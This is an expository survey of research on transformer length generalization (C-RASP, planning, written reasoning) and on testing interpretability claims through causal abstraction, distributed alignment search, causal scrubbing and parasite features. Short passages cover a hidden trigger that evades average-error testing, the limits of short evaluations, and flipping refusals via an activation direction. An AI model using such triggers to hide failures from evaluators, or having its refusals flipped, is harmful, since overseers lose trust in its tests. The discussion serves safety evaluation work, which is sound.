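Finding a program or proving that none exists used to require a separate argument for each language. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language is in plain C-RASP. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects strings can have on the states of the language's smallest DFA. PARITY has two effects, keeping the state and switching it, and the flip-flop has three. A DFA with n states can have up to n^n effects, so the procedure may still be slow for large automata.

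The procedure separates languages that look almost the same. The language (ab+bbaa)* contains every string made by joining copies of "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, while (ab+aabb)* uses "ab" and "aabb". Only the first is in C-RASP. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to longer strings in the first language but not in the second.

The running total of a's minus b's shows why. In (ab+aabb)*, the strings "abaab" and "aabba" both end on a total of 1, having reached 0 once, 1 three times and 2 once. But after "abaab" the next symbol must be "b", while after "aabba" it can be either letter. Which symbols can come next depends on whether the total was more recently at 0 or at 2, which is a flip-flop problem. A longer program could tell these two strings apart, but the procedure proves that no program handles every such case.

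In (ab+bbaa)*, a total of −1 is also ambiguous, because it occurs after both "b" and "bba", but here counting resolves the ambiguity. Whenever the total drops below 0, it must reach −2 before returning to 0, so each completed "bbaa" contributes two totals of −1 and one of −2. At a total of −1, the block has just begun if the number of −1s so far is one more than twice the number of −2s. If it is exactly twice the number of −2s, only the final "a" is missing.

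The number of states again gives no warning, since the smallest DFA for the language that fails has one state fewer:

| Language | States in smallest DFA | In C-RASP | Extends to longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of b's (PARITY) | 2 | no | no |
| Last symbol other than "e" is "b" (flip-flop) | 2 | no | no |
| (ab+aabb)* | 5 | no | no |
| (ab+bbaa)* | 6 | yes | yes |
| At least as many 1s as 0s (MAJORITY) | no DFA | yes | yes |

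Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested 125 regular languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on up to 500. The models had to predict the automaton's state at separator tokens placed between the symbols, so they couldn't infer the answer from the latest symbol alone. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages in C-RASP and collapsed for the others soon after strings exceeded the training length. Training on ten times as much data didn't change this pattern.

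These results show what the architecture can do at its best. For each language, the researchers kept the model size and settings that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect on short strings. The failures are more convincing because even these selected models failed, but a typical training run may handle longer strings from a C-RASP language less reliably than the results suggest.

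### The same obstacle in plans and written reasoning

Some more practical tasks also depend on what happened last. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) studies whether transformers can learn to check that a sequence of actions is legal and reaches its goal. In one example, each action adds balls of some colour to a bag or removes all the balls of that colour. The bag contains that colour after "add, remove, add" but not after "add, add, remove", although both sequences have two adds and one remove.

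If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that isn't, additions and removals must alternate, so comparing their numbers gives the right answer. Sarrof and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of objects, checking plans is in the extended version of C-RASP whenever every action changes each fact it is supposed to affect. It is also in C-RASP if actions can make facts true but never false. Without such restrictions, some planning problems contain the flip-flop, and they don't expect transformers to generalize to longer plans on those problems. Their experiments agreed with the theory.

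A transformer that writes out its reasoning can in principle carry out any computation, given enough steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this advantage largely disappears if the reasoning also has to extend to longer problems. With a fixed vocabulary, reasoning that a C-RASP program can generate solves only problems in TC0, a class that contains everything a standard transformer can compute without writing anything down.

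They also found a way round this limit, using the same idea as the alternating plans. The model labels each memory cell with its own "signpost" token and records every change to the cell as a pair of old and new values. It can then recover the current value by counting, without finding the latest entry. With an unlimited supply of signposts, transformers can learn to simulate any computation in a way that extends to longer inputs, again under an idealised model of learning. In experiments, signposts and records of changes improved length generalisation in small transformers, and using these formats in prompts also helped existing language models.

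### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee for C-RASP is that training on long enough strings will work, but it doesn't specify how long is enough. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can calculate this length in general. Suppose an algorithm could take a limit on program size and calculate a length such that any two C-RASP programs within the limit disagree on some string up to that length, unless they accept exactly the same strings. We could then decide whether a given program accepts any string at all by comparing it, on strings up to that length, with a program that accepts nothing. But no algorithm can decide this for every C-RASP program.

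But C-RASP programs can encode equations, for example by requiring the number of x's times the number of y's to equal the number of z's. Such a program accepts some string only if its equations have a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970, in answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide for all equations whether such a solution exists. The required length therefore grows faster than any function of the program's size that a computer could calculate. This holds even for programs with one count nested inside another, like the one for balanced parentheses.

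The result applies to C-RASP as a whole, but computable bounds exist for parts of it. Chen and colleagues had already found one for programs without nested counts, such as MAJORITY. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues found another for a fragment in which a program may compare counts with a constant, as in "at least five b's", but not with each other. This fragment is equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision, the kind that real hardware runs. For this fragment, the required length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case the learner needs a string that long.

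A computable bound can still be too large to be useful. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can recognise PARITY on strings with at most k b's by listing the allowed counts of b's (0, 2, 4 and so on). The theory therefore predicts that transformers will carry this rule over to longer inputs, but in experiments they fail at values as low as k = 50.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute the conflict to the number of training examples. They prove that two different programs in the fixed-precision fragment must disagree on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a, repeated 1,000 times". This lowers the bound on the number of examples from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. The program for restricted PARITY grows with k, so the bound is exponential in k (for scale, 2^50 is about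 10^15).

Checking that a string has more than k a's takes a much shorter program, because k appears in the program only once, as a binary number. The bound for this task is only polynomial in k, and transformers generalized to longer inputs much better on it. The explanation fits the experiments, but the bounds are upper limits, so they leave open whether restricted PARITY actually needs an astronomical number of examples.

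*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives explicit bounds on the number and length of training strings for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. If two such transformers agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on every string of any length. The proof builds an automaton that tracks both transformers until they disagree. Once the automaton leaves a state, it never returns, because a transformer doesn't discard what it has stored about earlier tokens. The automaton can therefore change state fewer than C times, so if the transformers disagree on any string, they also disagree on a short one.

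With a random sample of N strings of up to K symbols, the bound on later errors is proportional to 1/(N × a), where a is the probability of getting at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s, and s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. If s is 2 and C is 10, then a is 1/1,024 when K is 10 and about 0.59 when K is 20. Doubling K from 10 to 20 therefore lowers the bound as much as using about 600 times as many strings. Doubling K again lowers the bound by less than a factor of two. When K is below 10, a is 0 and the bound gives no assurance.

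For large language models, these numbers are too high to reach. C is the smaller of the values given by two formulas. For a model with 32 layers, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 64-dimensional attention heads and 8-bit numbers, both values exceed 10^100, even with an unspecified constant in the formulas set to 1. Much shorter strings may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

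The bound also concerns the average error on random strings. If a hidden trigger made a model fail only on inputs beginning with one particular sequence of 40 binary symbols, the model would fail on about one random string in a trillion, which would barely change the average.

### What an evaluator can infer from short tests

Success on short inputs is weak evidence about long ones when the task is provably outside C-RASP. Suppose an agent may delete files only if the user's latest message on the subject gave permission. If users can repeat themselves, for example by granting permission twice and then withdrawing it once, the agent's task is a flip-flop. A model that fails in conversations of 500 messages would still be expected to behave perfectly in conversations of 20. A safer design would keep the permission in ordinary software outside the model, or record each change of permission so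 that counting is enough.

If the task is in C-RASP, success on short inputs is more encouraging, because the architecture has a solution that extends to longer inputs and an idealised learner would eventually find it. But a particular model may not have found it. The guarantee is that in an endless series of transformers trained on ever longer strings, the errors eventually stop. A real model corresponds to one point in such a series, and in general nobody can calculate whether that point comes before or after the last error.

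Real training also differs from the idealised procedure, since it uses a sample of strings, may not fit them perfectly and doesn't explicitly minimise the complexity score. For example, a C-RASP program can recognise balanced parentheses, but the transformer that Schulz and colleagues trained on them got worse as the nesting deepened.

An evaluator can learn more by varying whatever the network might be tracking than by making test inputs longer at random. A test of counting would include counts that were rare in training, and a test of a flip-flop would put a long gap between the last relevant event and the question. The failures on PARITY show that such tests can expose a shortcut even at the training length.

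Most of this evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on a single task. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose not to test large language models, whose abilities also depend on the prompt and the training data. Many safety requirements, such as following the user's intentions throughout a long project, have no definition as a formal language, so nobody can yet say whether C-RASP can express them.

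## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

A probe that decodes X from a network's activations shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or has a circuit that computes it. Removing parts of the network gives better evidence of such a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits, checking how well each preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it has unnecessary parts. But a circuit could pass all these tests without anyone knowing what it computes. Causal abstraction adds a claim about which algorithm the network implements, stated so that an experiment can refute it.

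### Two algorithms with the same outputs

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four symbols, x1 to x4, and the answer is True if (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe two algorithms for it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

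The pairwise algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2), then answers True if B1 equals B2. The direct algorithm also computes whether the first pair matches (D1), but it works out its answer from all four symbols at once and never uses D1.

The two algorithms agree on every input, so ordinary testing can't separate them. A probe can't either, because it would decode "the first pair matches" perfectly from both B1 and D1. Forcing a value separates them. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so that both algorithms answer False. If we force the first-pair variable to "no match", the pairwise algorithm answers True, because B1 and B2 now agree, while the direct algorithm still answers False.

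### The commuting condition

Running the same comparison on a network requires an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network's activations represents each variable of the algorithm. (The name has nothing to do with AI alignment.) *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version that assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and ignores any remaining neurons. The map also translates each group's activations into a value of its variable.

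There are then two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first, then carry it out on the algorithm and run that. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both ways always give the same state:

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is its translation, and τ translates the network's states. The condition must hold for every intervention that has a translation, so a single mismatch refutes the claim.

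Some interventions on a network have no counterpart in the algorithm. For example, setting a neuron to a million may produce a state that doesn't correspond to any value of the algorithm's variable. Researchers therefore mostly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a base input, but replace the activations of one group of neurons with those from a run on a source input. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

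### One swap in full

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network with hand-set weights that is small enough to check on paper. Each symbol is 0 or 1. The first layer has four units, which compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1), max(0, x3 − x4) and max(0, x4 − x3). The first two are both 0 exactly when x1 = x2, so the alignment map assigns them to B1. It assigns the other two to B2.

Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the other two. The rest of the network computes the score |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q, and answers False if the score is positive and True otherwise. Here is what happens with 1, 1, 1, 0 as the base and 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source:

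| Run | Units for B1 | Units for B2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Base with the source's B1 units | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1.98 | True |

In the pairwise algorithm, the same swap sets B1 to "no match" while B2 remains "no match", so the algorithm also answers True. The network answers False on both inputs without the swap, so the swap can't have produced True just by transferring the source's answer. If the first two units stood for D1 in the direct algorithm, the answer would have stayed False, so this swap rules out the direct algorithm under that alignment map.

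Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The network has 16 possible inputs, so each variable has 256 combinations of base and source, and the network gives the predicted output for all of them. Geiger and colleagues used a computer to check every swap in a larger network that compares three shapes. That network has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations for one variable and 531,441 when B1 and B2 come from separate sources.

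An IIA below 100% means little without a baseline. Suppose a network follows the direct algorithm, and we test the units that hold D1 as if they held B1. Swapping their values never changes the output. But in half of all combinations of base and source, the first pair matches in both or in neither, so the pairwise algorithm also predicts no change, and the network scores 50% even though it never uses B1.

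A network can also get every answer right and still have an imperfect IIA. A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method suggests that if safety or fairness requires the network to follow a particular algorithm, an imperfect IIA could reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. The introduction also describes a way to train networks on the swaps, so that developers build in the structure they want instead of searching for it afterwards.

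### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely have separate neurons for each variable. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers who trained a network on hierarchical equality found no group of neurons that played the role of B1 or B2, but they did find the pairwise algorithm after rotating the axes used to describe the activations.

For example, suppose two neurons carry one variable in their sum and something else in their difference. The base activations are (3, 1) and the source activations are (1, 5). Copying the first neuron's activation from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which changes both the sum and the difference. To swap only the variable, we need the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference of 2, which gives (4, 2).

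Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a place in the network, and the number of directions that the variable may occupy there.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space, and take the first few of the new axes as the candidate directions.
3. Run the network on a base and a source. Replace the base's component along the candidate directions with the source's, and leave the rest of the activations alone.
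4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the one that the algorithm gives after the same swap.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs agree more often, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
6. Measure IIA on combinations of base and source that the search didn't use.

The last step guards against a rotation that fits only the examples used to find it. It doesn't rule out every false success, because the search selects directions that make the hypothesis appear true. A convincing result therefore also needs controls, such as repeating the search with a wrong algorithm or on an untrained network.

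### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole explanation at once. A hypothesis consists of a simple computation and a correspondence between its steps and parts of the network. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. One hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and nothing else matters. If so, A's activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are interchangeable, because both first numbers are greater than 3, and activations that don't matter are interchangeable with those from any input.

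The procedure makes all these replacements together, starting at the output and working backwards. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the value that the part supposedly computes, and does the same for the parts that feed into it. Everything else gets activations from random inputs. The researchers then measure how much of its performance the network keeps. They prefer real activations from other inputs because zeros or averages can put the network into states that never occur in normal use.

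In an interchange intervention, researchers usually swap in a different value and check that the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they swap in activations that should have the same value and check that performance doesn't drop. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the simple computation only to select inputs and never intervenes on it.

### A bracket checker and induction heads

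One test case was a three-layer transformer that classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. The researchers already had a plausible account of how it worked. In their account, the network applied the same two tests as the C-RASP program for balanced parentheses. Two attention heads indicated whether the counts of opening and closing parentheses were equal, and a third indicated whether the nesting depth ever went below zero.

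The researchers scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the strings. The first hypothesis scored 88%. They could not have known from this score alone that anything was missing, but plots of one head's output showed that the head also treated strings starting with a closing parenthesis as unbalanced. When they added this check to the counting heads' hypothesized role, the score rose to 93%.

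They then specified where the heads got their information. The score fell to 88% when they did this for the counting heads, 84% for the depth head and 72% for both. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, so small errors lower the score more. In the full version, a single run mixed activations from up to 51 inputs.

Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. The percentage looks high because it is measured against the loss from shuffling the network's outputs, which is large for a very confident network (4.30 here). The explanation may still be largely right, since each error that the replacements cause also adds a lot to such a network's loss.

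The other case was induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the latest word is "Harry", an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". In the usual account, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then finds a position marked with the current token and copies the token there.

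Redwood Research tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs, using web text on which induction was likely to help. The account recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised it so that the head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and more of its inputs could depend on the first layer's output at the current position. They also treated three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token as a special case. The revised account recovered 86%. The original account was partly right, but it left out much of what the heads did in this model.

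Comments under the post record later doubts about the project, including confusion about how to interpret the scores. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still thought the metric was the most reasonable one available, but that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model other than toy ones. The team stopped working on interpretability a few months after the post.

### From a logical program to a trained transformer

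In these two cases, the researchers built their hypotheses by studying the network. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), instead took theirs from theoretical work on what transformers can express. The task is to add 1 to a binary number. The program comes from B-RASP, a relative of C-RASP in which every intermediate value is true or false, and has three operations for each position of the answer:

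1. Retrieve the input bit at that position.
2. Compute the carry, which is 1 if every lower bit is 1.
3. Output 1 if exactly one of these two values is 1.

For 1011, the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1100. Lu and colleagues turned each operation into a variable of a causal model, which predicts how the answer changes when a variable's value is replaced with its value from another input. For example, the carry into the leftmost position of 0111 is 1. Copying that carry into a run on 1011 should change the leftmost bit of the answer from 1 to 0.

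They trained two-layer transformers on half of the possible 16-bit numbers, then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction encoding each variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.98 for the retrieved bit after the first layer's attention, 0.96 for the carry after the first MLP, and 0.97 for the output bit after the second MLP. Theory had predicted attention for the retrieved bit and MLPs for the carry and output bit. IIA stayed at 0.95 or above for numbers of 8 to 24 bits.

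The controls make the result more convincing. When the researchers replaced the third operation with a plain AND or OR, the score for the output bit fell to between 0.52 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 they give as chance. An untrained transformer scored about 0.5 on everything. In a network trained to subtract 1, the retrieved bit still scored 0.97, since subtraction also uses it, but the carry scored only 0.54.

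Lu and colleagues also compared the information that can be decoded from the network with the information the network uses. Linear probes decoded all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but when the researchers made swaps along the probes' directions instead of those found by DAS, IIA was only 0.68 to 0.82.

The result for the carry is better evidence than the result for the output bit, because a network could get the same answers without a separate variable for the carry. The result for the output bit is close to guaranteed, since any network that gets the answers right must contain the answer in its last layer.

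It is also puzzling that, after the first layer's attention, the retrieved bit scored 0.98 and the output bit only 0.52. In a random 16-bit number, the carry is 1 at only about one position in eight, and at all the others the output bit equals the retrieved bit. Swapping the retrieved bit should therefore usually have the same effect as swapping the output bit. Choosing inputs with more carries could explain the low score, but Lu and colleagues say they sampled uniformly from inputs that differ in the variable under test.

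They also repeated the search throughout training. The 16-bit network memorised its training examples by about step 1,800 but generalised only at about step 18,600. IIA stayed near chance until about step 12,500, then rose above 0.95 for all three variables, in the order in which the program uses them. Generalisation coincided with the appearance of this structure, at least in a small transformer trained on a single task.

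### What makes a system compute something

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early answers required only a mapping under which the system's state changes matched the algorithm's. Critics objected that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after re-describing the system's variables, for example by a rotation.

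The answer then depends on which re-descriptions are allowed. A complicated enough re-description turns even the direct algorithm into the pairwise one, and if any re-description is allowed, the definition becomes trivial, as the next section explains. Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept the broad definition, and treat whether an implementation explains anything as a separate question.

They also discuss when part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. D1 in the direct algorithm carries information about the first pair, but nothing uses that information. B1 meets all three conditions, because if we force it to "match" when the symbols differ, the answer will usually be wrong.

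An IIA just below 100% is harder to interpret because the network might be making an error. Suppose a network behaves like the pairwise algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm with an exception built in. The second description fits better, but the first is simpler and may predict more about new cases. We can't choose between them using only the swaps already performed.

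### What a passed test allows one to predict

A passed test supports predictions about the kinds of inputs and interventions it covered. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of swaps chosen in the same way would fail. This bound does not apply to inputs that the sampling could not have produced.

The hand-built network is a clear example of this limit. It passes every possible swap on inputs of 0 and 1, so the pairwise algorithm is an exact abstraction of it there. On the inputs 0, 200, 0 and 1, neither pair matches, so the right answer is True. But the network answers False, because p is 200 and q is 1, which makes the score 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01. Its first-layer units still correctly show that neither pair matches. The later layers go wrong because they respond to the size of the difference within a mismatched pair, which was always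 1 in the test.

The same limit applies to safety claims. Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that represents "this request is harmful", and show that swapping the value along it turns refusals into compliance and back. They can then predict the model's response to the kinds of request they tested. To predict that it will refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar style, they must also assume that such a request produces the correct value along that direction and that later layers respond to the value in the same way.

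There is sometimes evidence for such a premise. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues on tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables located with linear methods helped predict whether a model would still succeed after an incidental change to the task, such as giving prices in Turkish lira. Models tended to succeed when they had matched the new input to the existing algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that such predictions are more likely to work when researchers describe the algorithm's variables in terms native to the network, which is one reason to prefer rotations to more elaborate re-descriptions.

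## Why a causal test can be passed by the wrong explanation

A flexible enough alignment map can make a causal test succeed whatever the network does. Swaps normally distinguish the pairwise algorithm for hierarchical equality from the direct algorithm, which doesn't use its result for the first pair.

Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless turn the direct algorithm into the pairwise one by redescribing its variables. They keep D1, which records whether the first pair matches, and replace the answer with a new variable, here called E. E is "match" if D1 is "match" and the answer is True, or if D1 is "no match" and the answer is False. On every ordinary input, E correctly shows whether the second pair matches.

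Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False and E is "no match". If we force D1 to "no match" and hold E fixed, the answer has to become True, as it would in the pairwise algorithm. But the direct algorithm didn't compute that answer. Because E depends on the answer, we can change D1 while holding E fixed only by overwriting the answer by hand. Under the re-description, the experimenter's edit therefore performs a step of the computation in place of the algorithm.

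### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a trick of this kind is nearly always available. With no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text and digital images are.
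2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

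The theorem covers swaps of activations from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally use. Two algorithms that contradict each other can therefore both reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the same network.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. If we number the inputs, the map re-describes the activations for input 5 as the pair (5, 5) and those for input 9 as (9, 9), which is possible because no two inputs share activations. Each half of a pair identifies the input, so either half is enough to determine the value of any variable in any algorithm. The first half can therefore stand for the variable under test.

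When input 5 is the base and input 9 is the source, the swap gives (9, 5), a pair that no ordinary input produces. To continue the run, the map has to turn this pair back into activations. Nothing yet constrains which ones, so the proof can use activations that make the later layers output what the algorithm would output after the same swap. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

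If the task has 16 possible inputs, there are 240 ordered pairs of different inputs, so the map contains a table of 240 answers. That table implements the whole algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models, though earlier work suggests that it seldom does. The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built network in the previous section, because its first layer computes only differences and so has the same activations for the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1.

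### Untrained networks that pass

A map can exist in theory and still be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues tested whether this protects researchers in practice by running distributed alignment search (DAS) with a more powerful map. They trained a small invertible neural network instead of a rotation.

The first experiments used hierarchical equality and networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. With rotations, the IIA of the pairwise algorithm dropped in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network its variables were easy to reach. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. It was also above 80% in untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

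A related experiment used networks whose mechanism was known. The task takes six symbols in three pairs, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then joins the results with OR. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then joins the results with AND. The researchers trained the networks to use the first algorithm at a particular layer. At that layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm a perfect IIA and the second about 75%. More powerful non-linear maps almost eliminated this difference, even though it correctly reflected how the networks had been trained.

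They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With non-linear maps, IIA was perfect in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training.

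Running the same search on an untrained network exposes this kind of false success. If the search does equally well on random weights, its success on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The comparison is less decisive when the trained model scores only somewhat higher, because part of its score may still come from the map.

Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the map and a different set to test it, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. The trained model still aligned perfectly when they used a non-linear map and fairly well when they used a linear one. The map for the untrained model had probably learned which activations produce each name, which didn't help with new names.

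The new inputs have to differ in some relevant way from those used in the search. Held-out examples from the same distribution are not enough, since random networks scored 80% on such examples. Not every false explanation passes so easily. One proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality only stores a copy of the first symbol, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the non-linear map reached over 99% on those 1,000, presumably by memorising them. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a search with too little capacity or data may not find it.

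### The case for and against linear maps

The most direct reply to the theorem is to restrict the map. DAS normally allows only rotations, which can't contain a large table of answers. This restriction also gave more sensible results in the name task, where the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance during training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. In some cases a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

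Restricting the map can also make it miss variables, because networks don't have to store them linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. If a symbol appeared at several positions, the information about all of them lay along a single line, so no rotation could separate it.

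Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables the network uses, while one who allows any map can find variables it doesn't use. Reporting how IIA changes with the map's complexity helps, but no principle determines how much complexity is too much. Researchers who use probes had the same argument years earlier without settling it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, based on whether there is independent reason to expect a linear representation.

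### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Even a linear map can pass the causal test for the wrong reason. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that arises from two directions in activation space. Activations along the first direction differ between inputs but don't affect the output. Activations along the second can affect the output but are dormant, meaning that they don't vary between ordinary inputs. Swapping activations between inputs along a direction that lies between these two turns the difference along the first into a change along the second. The output then changes as predicted, although the network never uses that route by itself.

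Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also involve directions with no effect. Suppose a network records "plural" in two neurons, but only one of them affects later layers. The direction that best represents "plural" runs through both neurons, so part of it has no effect. Swapping values along that direction still swaps a genuine variable.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a broader problem that doesn't require a dormant direction. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But a linear map can make it appear that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

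Here is an example with made-up numbers. The model writes a plural verb if its activation along the number direction is clearly positive, and a singular verb if it is clearly negative. Both subjects are singular:

| Run | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.4 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.4 | is |
| First sentence with the second's sum swapped in | 0 | 0.6 | are |

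The map treats the sum of the two activations as the variable and leaves their difference unchanged. The sum is −1.4 for the man and 0.6 for the woman. Combining the woman's sum with the man's difference of −0.6 gives activations of 0 and 0.6, which make the verb plural. The difference in gender came from the inert neuron, and the map converted part of it into a change of grammatical number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

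They prove that an invertible linear map can do this under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must control the output, and the groups must be compact enough. To see what the last condition involves, suppose the map converts each unit of difference in gender into s units along the number direction. Let the groups lie at least d on either side of zero. If activations along the number direction never exceed m in size, and the output is settled beyond a threshold t, then a swap between groups always reaches the other side when s × 2d > m + t. A swap within a group must not change the output, so s times the group's spread has to be less than the smallest gap between any activation and the threshold. A suitable s exists whenever

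gap / spread > (m + t) / 2d

In the example, m is 0.4 and d is 1. If t is 0.1, the gap is 0.3 and each group can spread over almost 1.2 units. These conditions do not require the two directions to have any connection in the network. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found parasite features in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they found a feature that made the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number. This feature is easy to reject because the model writes "the woman is" when researchers don't intervene, but a parasite feature that fits the model's ordinary behaviour is more dangerous.

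Their example is carrying in addition. Llama3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and an earlier benchmark had suggested that it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. In "27 + 64", the units add up to 11, so there is a carry and the answer is 91. If the model uses this variable, swapping in its value from "18 + 11", which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Plain rotations had failed to locate the variable, but the slightly more flexible maps produced the predicted changes with high accuracy.

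Further checks suggested that the model doesn't use what the map found:

- **Removal.** With the two relevant dimensions removed, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.
- **Position.** The researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
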